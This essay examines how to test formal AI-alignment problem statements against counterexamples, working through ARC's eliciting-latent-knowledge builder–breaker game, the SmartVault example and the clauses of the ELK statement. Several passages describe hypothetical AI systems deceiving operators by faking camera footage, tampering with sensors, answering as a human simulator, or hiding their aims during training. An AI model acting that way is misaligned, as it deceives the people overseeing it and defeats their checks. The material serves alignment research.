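# Testing formal alignment problem statements with counterexamples

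## What a formal problem statement has to preserve

A formal problem statement is a precise list of conditions that a solution must meet. Researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, write these statements to stand in for worries first expressed in ordinary words. For instance, a powerful system might deceive the people who run it, or behave well in every test and then badly on some rare input. Nobody can prove or refute a worry stated this way, and two researchers who share it may disagree about whether a given technique deals with it. Two well-known restatements are the shutdown problem, which concerns agents that let people switch them off, and the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, published in 2021.

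A formal problem statement, or restatement, turns an informal worry, called the concern, into a precise list of conditions. For example, flatmates whose concern is a filthy kitchen might restate it as a house rule that there must be no dirty dishes in the sink at ten at night. The intended solution is for people to wash up. If one flatmate stacks the dirty plates in the bath instead, that is a degenerate solution, meaning that it meets every condition of the rule without addressing the concern. This can happen without bad faith, because any search that tries many candidates and keeps whatever passes the rule will eventually find a solution like this one.

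### Why researchers restate a concern

Paul Christiano, who founded ARC, explained his approach in *My research methodology* (2021). He was concerned about egregious misalignment, in which an AI strategically deceives him and resists his attempts to correct it. Whether a given training method produces such an AI depends on things nobody understands well, such as what large neural networks learn and how that changes as they grow. Christiano replaced this question with one he could work on with pen and paper, which was whether there is a competitive training algorithm for which no one can tell a plausible story that ends in egregious misalignment. Thinking up one such story usually takes less time than working out how an algorithm behaves in practice, so researchers can test and discard ideas quickly. He also had a hunch that people surprisingly often either solve theory problems or come to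 see clearly why they can't. He admitted that his question was still "incredibly imprecise", since he had no exact account of what makes a story plausible.

ARC has since produced a more mathematical example. It starts from the concern that a model might do something catastrophic on inputs too rare to turn up in any test. ARC's researchers have restated part of this concern as the Matching Sampling Principle, a conjecture about estimating a network's average output from its weights. It states that, for any type of network and any degree of precision, some method can do this at least as well as running the network on random inputs, on average over random networks of that type. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), an ARC researcher giving his own views rather than the organisation's explained that this restatement lets people work on separate pieces of the problem in parallel, and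 lets ARC hand a piece to an academic who knows one class of functions well.

Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to detect when a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. He also wrote that this idea sounds sensible in English, but that nobody has turned it into a well-defined conjecture and it is mostly on hold.

The drawback of handing over an estimation problem is that the academic who takes it on works from the statement, without the concern that led others to write it. She therefore has no particular reason to notice if a clever answer would be useless for safety.

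### Three conditions for a faithful restatement

Let X be the set of everything that anyone could offer as a solution. Within X, let S be the candidates that satisfy every condition of the statement, R the candidates that would relieve the concern, and I the intended solutions. A restatement is faithful when the following hold:

- Relief: S ⊆ R. Whatever satisfies the statement relieves the concern.
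- Inclusion: I ⊆ S. The intended solution satisfies the statement.
- Solvability: S ≠ ∅. Something satisfies the statement at all.

The rule about the sink fails relief. The degenerate solutions are exactly the members of S that lie outside R, and the bath is one of them.

Suppose the flatmates respond with a new rule that every dirty plate must go through the dishwasher by ten. The flatmate who scrubs her plates by hand, and gets them cleaner than the machine does, breaks this rule. She is doing what everyone hoped for, so the rule fails inclusion.

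Solvability fails if, for example, each person must wash their own plate before leaving the table but the sink is on the other side of the room, so nobody can comply. Showing this takes an argument about every possible way of complying, rather than an example of a single plate or flatmate. Failures of solvability therefore tend to be harder to establish than the other two.

If an intended solution exists, inclusion implies solvability. But people who pose an open problem rarely know that one exists. They can describe the answer they hope for even when I is empty, and inclusion then holds trivially. An impossible statement also satisfies relief trivially, because the empty set is a subset of every set. Adding clauses to rule out degenerate solutions can therefore only help relief, but each clause risks excluding the intended solution or all solutions. Deleting clauses has the opposite effect,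 and in the extreme case the worthless statement "anything will do" satisfies both inclusion and solvability.

Membership in S is precisely defined if the formal statement is well written, and a computer can sometimes check it, whereas membership in R and I depends on what people were worried about and what they hoped for. No proof can establish relief from the statement alone, because someone has to look at the candidates in S and judge whether they would help.

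Whether a solution would relieve the worry depends on what else is in place. An excellent estimator for random networks would not alone relieve anyone's worry about a trained one. The ARC researcher lists other things the plan needs, including tools for spotting the structure that training adds to the weights and a way to deal with real-world inputs. It seems fair to accept a problem statement on this criterion if a solution would finish the part of the plan that the statement covers. Whoever proposes the statement then needs to argue separately that the parts together would relieve the worry.

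Even in mathematics, where problems start out far more precise than any worry about AI, a formal statement can be solved without resolving the question behind it. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open problems for testing AI systems, dropped Vaught's conjecture during review. The conjecture concerns how many countable models a logical theory can have, where a model is roughly a structure in which the theory's axioms hold. Stated only in terms of the sizes of sets, the conjecture is that this number is either countable or as large as the set of real numbers. The continuum hypothesis is that no size lies between those two, so anyone who assumes it can prove this version of the conjecture without learning anything about theories or their models.

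### Breaking a proposal and breaking a statement

Researchers use "counterexample" for two findings that call for opposite responses. A counterexample to a proposal is a case in which the proposed solution fails to meet the problem statement. A counterexample to a problem statement shows that the statement fails to capture the concern behind it. It is either a degenerate solution that the statement allows or an intended solution that it excludes.

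A proposal p belongs to S if it meets the conditions in every situation w that the statement covers. A counterexample to the proposal is a single w where p fails, while a counterexample to the statement through relief is a proposal that meets the conditions in every w and still does no good.

One of Christiano's examples shows how easily people can confuse the two. The proposal is to train a model that predicts what cameras will record after each possible action, have people rate the predicted videos, and let the AI search for plans whose videos earn high ratings. In Christiano's story of how this goes wrong, the model understands the world better than the raters do. Under some plans, the AI acquires influence in ways the raters cannot see and uses it to make the cameras record a convincing fiction. The fiction looks better than any real future, so the search selects one of these plans.

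Suppose the statement says that the AI must never deceive its operators. The story in which the AI's plan fakes the footage is then a counterexample to the proposed algorithm, which fails to meet the statement, and the remedy is to find a better algorithm. But suppose the statement instead expresses the concern as "people who watch the predicted video rate the outcome highly". The plan that fakes the footage satisfies this, so the same story is now a counterexample to the statement itself. Looking for a better algorithm is then the wrong response, because a better algorithm would only find the fake more reliably.

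Testing a problem statement means searching for counterexamples to the statement itself. Counterexamples to proposals are still worth studying to learn the method, because the techniques are much the same and it is easier to tell when a counterexample has succeeded.

Mathematicians who write problems for AI systems have some evidence of how often a formal statement fails to capture the intended problem. Many of them use Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a project of researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities, is a collection of 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open conjectures. Its maintainers call these failures misformalizations and sort them by origin. In a translation error, the formalizer misstated an informal text that was accurate and explicit. In an underspecified problem,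 the informal text was accurate but left something out. In a source error, the informal text itself did not say what was intended. The maintainers have fixed 291 misformalizations so far. They regularly run automated provers on the whole collection, and when they inspect the resulting proofs and disproofs by hand, they mainly find misstated problems.

Erdős Problem 978, from the list of problems that the mathematician Paul Erdős left behind, asks whether a polynomial f of degree k takes infinitely many values that are free of (k − 2)th powers. Read literally, the question has a trivial answer for some polynomials. If some prime's (k − 2)th power divides every value of f, the answer is no. According to *Formal Conjectures*, repeated attempts to write the problem in Lean led to a new informal version with several extra hypotheses, one of which rules out this case.

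Translation errors, at least, may be disappearing. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave AI systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate into Lean. Their agent, built on GPT-5.2, produced valid Lean for 87.2% of them, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7% as faithful, and human reviewers confirmed that most of the gap came from real mistakes. For two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, an AI-run review attributed only 4 of 54 rejections to translation errors and most of the rest to the judge. In textbook mathematics, though, a translator can compare its work against a correct informal sentence, which a concern about deceptive AI lacks. Restating such a concern is much closer to the underspecified problems and the source errors, and better translators don't obviously help with those.

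### Why misstated problems matter more now

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased AI model, which it had set to work on roughly 4,000 problems, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. OpenAI called them raw research data and conceded that results without a formal proof might contain flaws, as Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported. The company withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error and revised 14 others, some of them because of problems with the statements or hypotheses, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. About 42% of the results came with a complete Lean proof, but Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026)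 noted in *On mass-produced math*, four days after the release, that no one had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A mathematician who spends years on a badly stated problem will probably notice that it is badly stated. OpenAI's model spent the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro on each result, on average, according to the company, so people don't get that chance to notice, and a problem may be solved as written before anyone has checked whether it was stated correctly.

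Something similar had already happened on a small scale. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof that settled one version of a problem. The problem's wording on the Erdős problems website was vague, so nobody could say whether this was the version Erdős had meant. Participants came to regard the problem as fully solved only later.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof is roughly 17 million lines of Lean, and the organisation that develops Lean declared "full confidence" in it a day later, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. On the same day as the announcement, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University posted a paper on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.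 Lean confirms only that the code proves the statement at the top of the file, and Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the two teams had by then reported checking that either statement was the real problem. That check should be quick for the Riemann hypothesis. Leech and his co-authors make a similar point about one of OpenAI's results on the Riemann zeta function, because the result's Lean statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition.

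OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, from September, shows why a carefully prepared statement matters. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, found that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one. In one lemma, for example, the written proof claims a bound that uses four extra derivatives, but the Lean code needs five. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong, and according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. There is good reason to believe him about the formal statement, because OpenAI took it, with only technical adaptations, from *Formal Conjectures*, whose contributors had written and reviewed it before the proof appeared.

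## The builder–breaker game and its rules

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) organises the search for counterexamples to proposals as a game. The builder proposes a way to train an AI system, and the breaker looks for a situation in which the training would go wrong. One researcher can alternate between the two roles, as Christiano says he does in his own work. The game directly tests training strategies rather than problem statements, but the players must decide in every round what counts as a failure. Christiano and his co-authors think it is hard even to say what you want from a solution until you have a concrete situation to consider.

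### The SmartVault and its two reporters

The ELK report's example is the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond from thieves. Its owner can watch the diamond through a camera but doesn't know how to work the machinery, so an AI does it. The core of this AI is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the footage that would follow. The AI searches for actions whose predicted footage people would rate highly, as in Christiano's camera example.

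Many action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one that ends with a fake diamond on the pedestal or a doctored camera can look perfect on video. The owner could install more cameras, but "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" avoids relying on that because it might stop working once the AI's plans are sophisticated enough, and because the owner would be buying sensors to protect the diamond from her own security system.

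The authors would rather ask the AI. If the predictor correctly forecasts what a doctored camera will show, its calculations must account for the doctoring. They therefore add a reporter, a part of the model that shares the predictor's work on figuring out what is going on and answers questions in ordinary language. If the reporter answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still on the pedestal, people can reject the plan without understanding how the theft works.

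To say what a good reporter would do, the authors need a picture of how the predictor works. They suppose that it uses a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities attached and arrows showing which variables depend on which. The predictor fills in the first part of the video and the actions, works out how likely each combination of values is for everything else, and reads off the second part of the video. In this picture, people have a Bayes net of their own. They see the actions and the whole video, infer the rest, and answer questions from the relevant variables.

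The authors want the reporter to be a direct translator, which converts the predictor's conclusions into the variables that people use. For example, the predictor might have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there, while a person has a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks which of the person's values covers that point.

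The human simulator uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person who saw them would believe, and it answers from that. It does not use the predictor's conclusions about anything off camera. If a fake diamond would fool the person, it answers that the diamond is safe.

Let x be a case, consisting of the actions and the video. Let z(x) be what the predictor has inferred about the hidden state of the vault, let T translate the predictor's variables into human ones, and let B(x) be the beliefs a person would form from x. The direct translator answers from T(z(x)), and the human simulator answers from B(x). The two disagree only when a person would be wrong about something the predictor has right, or the reverse.

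### The five steps of a round

Each round of the game goes as follows:

1. The builder proposes a training strategy.
2. The breaker proposes a test case, which is a hypothetical world where the strategy might fail.
3. The builder describes the reporter that the strategy ought to produce in that test case.
4. The breaker describes a bad reporter that the strategy could produce instead.
5. The builder can argue that the breaker's scenario is implausible. This may mean asking for more details until an inconsistency turns up, or showing that training would produce the desired reporter after all.

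If the builder wins, play returns to step 2 and the breaker has to find another test case. If the breaker wins, play returns to step 1 and the builder has to find another strategy. In practice, Christiano and colleagues often go back to step 3 first, so that the builder can revise the desired reporter, perhaps with an idea from the bad reporter. They return to step 1 or 2 only when this exchange has settled.

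The stakes are lopsided. A win for the breaker eliminates the strategy, while a win for the builder only deals with one test case.

Christiano gave an example of step 5 in *My research methodology*. The proposal was imitative generalisation, which searches for a model of the world that people can understand and that helps them predict the data. In his failure story, the best model describes everything in terms of atoms. Extra facts about how atoms relate to diamonds or people would make the model more complicated without improving its predictions, so the search leaves them out, and people can't use the model to check on anything they care about. This story turned out to be impossible, because no computer can run a detailed simulation of a world that contains the computer itself. The builder would have won at this point, but Christiano repaired the story by supposing that the model reasons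 about some things at a high level and is still lower-level than people are used to, or simply alien to them. The repaired story had the same difficulty, so he counted the failure as real.

### First round: training on easy questions

The builder can't train the reporter on the cases that matter most, because people would often label them wrongly. So the first strategy is to train it only on easy cases, where a weak AI operates the vault, any tampering it attempts is obvious, and people can be confident of the right answers. The builder hopes that a reporter that answers easy questions correctly will also answer hard ones honestly. This is plausible because the predictor has already computed what is happening, and translating that information may be the most natural way to answer.

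The breaker proposes a test case in which the predictor and the people use different Bayes nets. The builder names the direct translator as the desired reporter, and the breaker offers the human simulator as the bad one.

On the easy cases people's beliefs are right, so T(z(x)) and B(x) give the same answers. Both reporters get every training question right, so their scores don't favour either one. If the labellers make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistakes while the direct translator is penalised for correct answers. The authors assume that there are no such mistakes, which favours the builder, but the strategy still fails.

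The breaker wins even though training might happen to find the direct translator, because nothing in the strategy makes that happen and one plausible way to fail is enough under the worst-case standard. If training finds the human simulator instead, the AI again gets good ratings for plans that fool people. The builder therefore needs a new strategy.

### Second round: labels from a human operator

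In the first round, every label came from somebody watching the video. The builder now proposes that a trusted person operate the vault by hand, try to fool the people watching, and then label the data herself. She knows what she did, so her labels are correct in some cases where an observer's would be wrong.

Suppose the camera has a hundred software vulnerabilities that a person could think of if she went looking. The operator comes up with numbers 7, 9 and 42 and builds her plan around number 9. An observer who sees the video and the actions happens to think of numbers 12, 17 and 90. He finds no sign that anyone has exploited those, and he concludes that nothing is wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer now gives the wrong answer on a training question, and the direct translator gives the right one. (Sometimes the operator's trick will fool the predictor as well, and then the direct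 translator also loses marks.)

If there were only a hundred possibilities, the observer could check them all. In general he couldn't, because the number of possibilities grows exponentially. For example, if an operator writes some text and encrypts it, an observer exactly as clever as her would take exponentially long to work out what she wrote.

The builder has defeated the original human simulator. But the operator still thought of her plan using the human Bayes net, and the observer would understand it if she explained it. The breaker's new bad reporter does inference in that same net, but more thoroughly than any observer would. It checks for signs of all one hundred vulnerabilities, finds signs of number 9, and answers that someone has tampered with the camera.

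A reporter that did this perfectly would need an impossible amount of computation, and the builder could fairly object to that. The breaker therefore proposes a reporter that does the best inference it can. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" argues that this is enough. If the predictor correctly forecast that the doctored camera would show nothing unusual, it must have identified the vulnerability the operator used, and a reporter doing its best in the human net can then identify it too. If the predictor missed the vulnerability, the direct translator also gets the question wrong. Either way, the direct translator has no advantage on any training question. The paper acknowledges that this argument has subtleties and returns to them when it considers how much computation each reporter needs.

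The two reporters can give different answers after training. The SmartVault's AI might discover that a quirk of transistors lets it corrupt the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless, using physics that no human understands. The human Bayes net has no variable for this, so inference within it cannot detect the attack. The breaker's reporter would therefore miss tampering that the direct translator would report.

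A reasonable objection is that the bad reporter has in effect learned to predict what an operator would answer, and operators know about their own tricks. If it sees an extremely unlikely sequence of events in the vault, it should arguably infer that the operator planned it. Christiano and colleagues concede that a surprised operator who stumbled on the attack by luck isn't the most likely explanation. They still think a model could plausibly generalise that way, because it never saw anything so improbable in training. They add that the most likely explanation might be even worse for the builder, for example that someone has killed the operator and a more intelligent AI is now making the decisions.

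The breaker wins again because people don't understand enough, so the builder next proposes having AI assistants help them do science until they do. The breaker replies that gradient descent, the standard method of training neural networks by many small adjustments, might acquire some knowledge far more efficiently than science can. Teaching people everything the SmartVault's AI knows could then take far more resources than training the AI did, and the authors want a solution that takes only slightly more. A builder could still win this round at step 5 by showing that groups of people doing science can learn whatever gradient descent can learn. The authors say this would be a valid move, but they don't see how to make it.

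### What a valid counterexample has to show

A breaker who has merely described an unhelpful reporter hasn't won. In ELK, the breaker has to argue for three things.

- **The model understands the question.** It is enough if the model can predict how people would answer almost any hypothetical question about what the words mean.
- **The answer is unambiguously wrong.** The question should be about something concrete in the world that people easily understand, and the case should be a clear one. Running off with the diamond and leaving a fake is clearly robbery. Swapping the diamond's atoms for new carbon atoms one at a time over many years is a borderline case, and the breaker can't use it.
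- **The model knows that the answer is wrong.** The best evidence is that the model correctly predicts the visible consequences of an event while answering that the event didn't happen.

Suppose the camera will show a diamond after a plan is carried out, but only because the AI has put a fake one there. The predictor gets the footage right because it has represented the swap. It can also predict what people say about diamonds and about things being "still in the room". If the reporter then answers that the diamond is still in the room, the breaker has all three things a counterexample needs. The human simulator makes this easy for the breaker because it gives wrong answers even when the question is simple and the predictor understands the world well.

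The requirement about knowledge is the most important and the hardest to define. The authors have no formal definition of knowledge, so they rely on cases where nobody would seriously dispute that the model knew better. This makes it harder for the breaker to win, and a strategy with no clear counterexamples might still have ambiguous ones. The authors would still consider such a strategy very promising progress.

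Players also leave a lot vague. The builder usually starts with a broad idea, such as labelling only the cases people are sure about, and the breaker tries to defeat every strategy of that kind at once. If that proves difficult, the builder fills in more details, which gives the breaker more to attack. Either player must be able to make a vague step more precise whenever the other asks. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a mathematician who leaves a proof informal because she expects she could formalise it. If they cannot make a counterexample precise, they take it as a sign that they have trusted their intuitions too far.

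Bayes nets satisfy this rule even though no real neural network reasons so tidily, because the breaker doesn't have to describe a likely predictor. Reasoning with a Bayes net is neither contradictory nor physically impossible, and it seems a plausible way to think about some parts of the world some of the time. If the predictor happened to work that way, however unlikely that is, the strategy would have to succeed. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also says it would be odd for a strategy to work on a messy predictor and fail on a tidy one, and it reports similar results from several other simple test cases. Those results are only somewhat reassuring, because the other cases were simple too.

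The breaker can't use every possible counterexample. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* ignores a reporter that answers correctly until the year is 2022 and then says "banana", on the view that ordinary ways of discouraging needless complexity in training would get rid of it. A counterexample has to be plausible, so much depends on what the breaker can call plausible.

### How plausible a failure story must be

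Christiano had described much the same method earlier in 2021, in *My research methodology*, without naming the two players. If he couldn't find a plausible story about how an algorithm fails, he made the algorithm more concrete, which usually made failures easier to find. If every algorithm seemed bound to fail, he added details to the failure stories to see if any stopped being plausible. Sometimes he added an assumption about the world that seemed to make alignment possible, and threw out every story that violated it.

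He described two ways to finish. In the better one, he has a precise algorithm, can't tell a failure story about it, and moves on to building it and seeing how it works. In the other, he combines the failure stories into an account of why alignment might be impossible, which would at least show where the fundamental difficulty lies. Even in the better case, he expected convincing arguments and some years of failed attempts to find a plausible failure, rather than a proof of safety. He also expected a great deal of practical work to remain.

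A commenter on the post proposed a scale of strictness with five levels, each giving the point at which a researcher is satisfied with an alignment scheme:

1. Naive alignment: there is a story about how the scheme works.
2. Typical-case alignment: after the researcher has tried hard to think of failures, failure still doesn't seem the most likely outcome.
3. Worst-case alignment: after the same effort, the researcher can't think of any plausible failure.
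4. Ordinary paranoia: the researcher can't think of any failure that is logically and physically possible.
5. Security mindset: on top of that, the researcher can write out an argument that the scheme won't fail, from concrete premises that are each very likely to be true.

The commenter classed Christiano's method as worst-case alignment and asked him what "plausible" meant, arguing that a loose enough meaning would turn the method into ordinary paranoia and a strict enough one into typical-case alignment. Christiano answered that he saw no need for a firm line between worst-case alignment and ordinary paranoia. As the work continued, he said, the most plausible remaining failure should become less and less plausible, until it was obviously not worth worrying about. He regarded the security mindset as a later stopping point in the same process, and expected experiments to take over from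 theory as researchers approached it.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, liked the method but wanted to know when a failure story is compelling enough to justify going back to designing algorithms. His example was iterated amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge an AI's work. Christiano had worked on it for years. Early on, people had pointed out that it would struggle to translate between two languages if the people involved knew only one of them. The argument that later persuaded Christiano to look elsewhere seemed to Shah to be a clearer version of the same complaint, so he asked why the original complaint hadn't been enough.

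Christiano replied that he treats a story as "plausible until proven implausible", so his bar for accepting a failure story is low. He also doubted that he had ever been unable to tell one about iterated amplification. Until about mid-2017 he had thought that something like it could work without too many big changes, and he saw no clean line between changing an algorithm a lot and replacing it. By this account, the rule determines whether a proposal has failed, and the researcher then judges whether to repair it or give up on it.

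With a bar this low, the breaker might be able to win every round with the same story: the designers overlooked some circumstance, it arose, and the AI did something terrible. Shah also raised this in the comments. Christiano agreed that he starts with such a story, but he then tries to say what the model has learned, why that works in training, and why it leads to disaster in the new circumstance. Often the story stops making sense as he adds detail. He can't specify every parameter, so at some point he has to stop and accept that the story seems plausible enough. He acknowledged that this takes discretion, and Shah said he didn't think he could yet make the same calls himself. This seems to be a weakness in the method, because two careful people could play the same round and disagree about who won, and the rules provide no way to settle it.

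Christiano and colleagues give two reasons for using the worst-case standard. First, a technique that works on human-level AI may stop working soon afterwards, for example if it depends on AI systems being unable to outsmart people, and there may be little warning and little time to invent something else. Second, the standard is convenient. Working on paper is quick, and researchers can test an algorithm on very simple cases because it has to work in every case. The second reason applies even if the worst case is unlikely, but it only justifies starting with this standard, not rejecting everything that fails it.

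### Using the game to clarify concepts

Abram Demski argued in *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion* that the game also helps clarify confused concepts. He prefers to treat it as a cooperative game in which both players want to know which plans are safe. Roughly, the breaker is responsible for not accepting a bad plan, and the builder for not rejecting a good one.

On his account, the builder tries to write an argument for safety that rests on a few clearly stated and very plausible assumptions. The breaker can attack it in two ways. The first is to show that an assumption is doubtful by describing a plausible case in which it is false. The second is to show a gap in the reasoning by describing a case that satisfies all the assumptions and still ends badly. The second attack is close to finding a degenerate solution.

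Early in the game, the plans and the objections are both informal. A good breaker objects to a plan's central idea, so that the objection rules out as many similar plans as possible. If the breaker can find only minor technical problems, Demski takes that as a sign that the plan is worth writing out in more detail. As the players add detail, they keep running into the same words, such as "agent", "optimisation", "values" and "beliefs", which they have to define before they can go on. Demski suggests that readers play the game themselves on the whole problem of avoiding an AI catastrophe until they have a vague plan in English, then list the terms that need a better definition before anyone could judge the plan, and try to define them.

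This helps protect researchers from formalising the wrong thing. Someone who solves an established sub-problem in isolation can't be confident that the solution will fit into any overall plan. Demski thinks it is best to state sub-problems informally while the key concepts remain unclear, and to leave room for several possible formalisations. Formalising a sub-problem too early would commit everyone to one of them.

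He also warns that someone who reads a lot about wireheading could wrongly conclude that researchers confidently predict it. Wireheading is when an AI takes control of its own reward signal instead of doing the task the reward was for. Researchers who discuss it are usually speaking as breakers, pointing out that rewards alone can't rule it out. If someone proposed a plan that depended on AI systems wireheading, the breaker would instead ask what happens if they don't.

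Demski lets the builder argue that a plan is probably safe, as long as the builder states the probabilities the argument relies on, whereas the ELK report requires a plan to work in the worst case. In his example, the builder assumes that at least one coin will come up heads, and the breaker objects that they might all come up tails. With ten coins the chance of that is 1 in 1,024, which may be too high if the stakes are catastrophic. With billions of coins the chance is negligible. The breaker can also argue that one improbable counterexample suggests many more like it, which together are too probable to dismiss.

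Alex Turner (TurnTrout) objected in the comments that the game leads people to accept one speculative danger after another as a constraint, until they are searching a "tiny and contorted part of solution-space" and have lost touch with the real problem.

His example also involved a diamond. A network that has already learned a lot by imitating human data is rewarded for approaching diamonds. A breaker will say that it might learn to care about the reward process instead, since both goals fit the feedback. Turner conjectured that such a network wouldn't start out with a detailed model of its own training. If so, the first updates could attach its motivation to the concept of a diamond, and an interest in the reward process might never develop. He conceded that this argument could fail, but he objected that people hear the breaker's point and conclude that basic reinforcement learning won't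 work, when they should ask which training conditions would make the danger real. Experiments could help answer that, and by assuming the worst, people reject the fixes he considered most promising.

Demski replied that the builder is free to make this argument. He thinks of the game as a search in which a counterexample makes a region look less promising but doesn't rule it out, so you can return to it if other regions turn out worse. If the breaker identifies an assumption that an experiment could check, running the experiment is a good next move. Turner accepted much of this. He said he had been criticising the game as he remembered people playing it, which might differ from the game Demski described.

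They still disagreed about how much experiments can show. Demski doubted that observations of today's networks carry over to much more capable ones. A large enough network might contain the beginnings of both motivations from the start, so training would have to favour the right one. Turner expected training to move mostly towards things simpler than a model of the training process. Demski called this a crux. If he had good reason to believe some measure of simplicity filtered out models of the training process, he would consider the problem of AI systems that hide their real aims during training basically solved. But he knew of nobody who had successfully made that argument.

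Demski's reply works for his own version of the game but less well for ARC's. When the builder can argue from probabilities, Turner's conjecture is a legitimate defence, and evidence can strengthen it. Under the worst-case standard, the breaker only has to describe a plausible world in which the conjecture is false, and even Turner allowed that it might be. The builder would then have to rule that world out or adopt the conjecture as an explicit assumption, as Christiano sometimes does. So Turner is right that the strict rule discards strategies that might well work. This is a serious drawback for someone who has to deploy a system next year, but it matters less to someone testing whether a list of conditions is enough to guarantee safety, because a guarantee that holds only if training goes well is weak.

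### The authors' odds and what followed

The ELK report included predictions about how well the game would work. Its authors disagreed, so the numbers are Christiano's alone. He gave perhaps a 50% chance that ELK can be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture of the problem. In his earlier post he had guessed a 25–50% chance of finding a whole alignment strategy with no plausible failure story. Christiano and colleagues were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would make significant progress towards either a solution or an understanding of why the problem is hard.

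They did this because their view of the core difficulty had changed. At first they thought it was finding any scoring rule that makes training prefer the direct translator to the human simulator. By the time they published, several of their techniques could handle the simplest version of that problem, and they were no longer sure that the difficulty was fundamental rather than a lot of technical problems with particular approaches.

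Eleven months later, in *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), Christiano described a new approach that he had developed with Mark Xu, one of his co-authors on the ELK report. It started from the same example of a diamond and doctored cameras. In a later summary, ARC described its approach to ELK as a search for the "reason" behind particular correlations in a model's output. A camera can show a diamond because the diamond is there or because somebody has tampered with the camera, and a method that could tell these reasons apart would reveal the tampering. The approach was a change of direction within the year, but it is less clear that it was major progress, so someone could reasonably score the 25% forecast either way.

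ARC has since written that it no longer pursues most of the approaches in the ELK report. It has also mostly paused its work on mechanistic anomaly detection, and the Matching Sampling Principle is now central to its agenda. One ARC researcher wrote that in 2025 the organisation made conceptual and theoretical progress faster than at any time since his first internship there in 2022. This progress came well after Christiano's one-year deadline, and much of it concerns estimation problems that are not in the ELK report.

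The 50% forecast had no deadline, so the passing years can't refute it. Nobody seems to have reached either of the two endings Christiano described, a strategy that survives every attack or a hard case that explains why no strategy can. Several years without a solution should lower the odds somewhat. But the abandoned approaches are weaker evidence than they look, because ARC may have dropped some for something more promising without finding a counterexample.

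## The ELK problem statement, clause by clause

In the SmartVault rounds, the builder and the breaker argued about training strategies and took the goal for granted. A breaker can also attack the goal, which Christiano and colleagues stated in an appendix as a self-contained problem that doesn't mention diamonds or cameras.

### The statement in symbols

The starting point is an ordinary AI system that someone might build without worrying about hidden knowledge. The authors call it the unaligned benchmark, and it has three parts:

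- an architecture M(θ), which is a network whose behaviour depends on adjustable parameters θ
- a loss function ℒ, which scores the network, with lower scores being better. It might measure errors in predicting real-world video, for example, or in predicting how people would label images.
- an optimisation algorithm, which finds parameters θ* that make the loss small.

The builder has to supply a modified architecture M⁺. It takes the same inputs as M and produces the same outputs, and after producing them it can answer a question Q in natural language. The builder also has to supply a training procedure for M⁺ that uses a similar amount of computation to the original. This could mean training M⁺ on a new loss from the start, or training the benchmark first and then fine-tuning it. If θ⁺ stands for the parameters that result, the solution succeeds when M⁺(θ⁺) meets three conditions:

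- **Running time:** it runs in similar time to M(θ*).
- **Loss:** when nobody asks it a question, its loss ℒ is similar to that of M(θ*).
- **Answers:** when somebody asks Q, it gives an answer A that it does not unambiguously "know" is worse than another answer A′.

In the SmartVault, M is the predictor, ℒ measures how far its predicted footage is from the real footage, and M⁺ is the predictor with a reporter attached. The statement doesn't quantify "similar". When a reader asked about this, ARC answered that training the reporter might take around 10% as much compute as training the predictor. Doubling the reporter's compute would only raise that to 20%, whereas interfering with how the predictor learns could make its predictions much worse.

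### Deleting and replacing clauses

We can find out what a clause is for by removing it and looking for something that then qualifies but shouldn't. Christiano and colleagues don't go through their statement this way, but they make some of the same points, as do readers who sent in questions during ARC's ELK prize contest in early 2022. The rest of the exercise illustrates the method.

If the builder no longer has to match the benchmark's loss, a predictor that always forecasts a motionless, empty room qualifies, because it has no knowledge of the vault that it could fail to report. When a reader asked for a strategy that solves ELK but sacrifices too much capability to be useful, ARC suggested a less trivial example, which was to train the model to predict what humans would predict instead of what will really happen. Such a model would have little knowledge that humans lack.

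A weak, honest predictor keeps its owner safe from being deceived by it, but it is still a degenerate solution because it doesn't protect anyone from systems that other people deploy. Christiano and colleagues worry about those systems too. They think that choosing incomprehensible plans by their predicted consequences might turn out to be very effective, and that someone might then deploy a system that does so despite the risks.

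The effect of removing the limit on training computation is less clear. The builder can return to having AI assistants help people do science until they understand everything the predictor knows, a strategy the breaker had defeated only by pointing out that it needed too much computation. One reader asked whether ARC considered "ELK-unlimited", the problem without the competitiveness requirement, solved. The reader suspected it was still open, because most of the counterexamples they could think of didn't depend much on the amount of computation. ARC guessed that the science strategy would still fail, at least without a lot more work, though the counterexamples would be weirder and less obvious. In another reply, ARC said it didn't know of any solution whose only problem was needing a very large amount of computation, and that finding one would probably be major progress.

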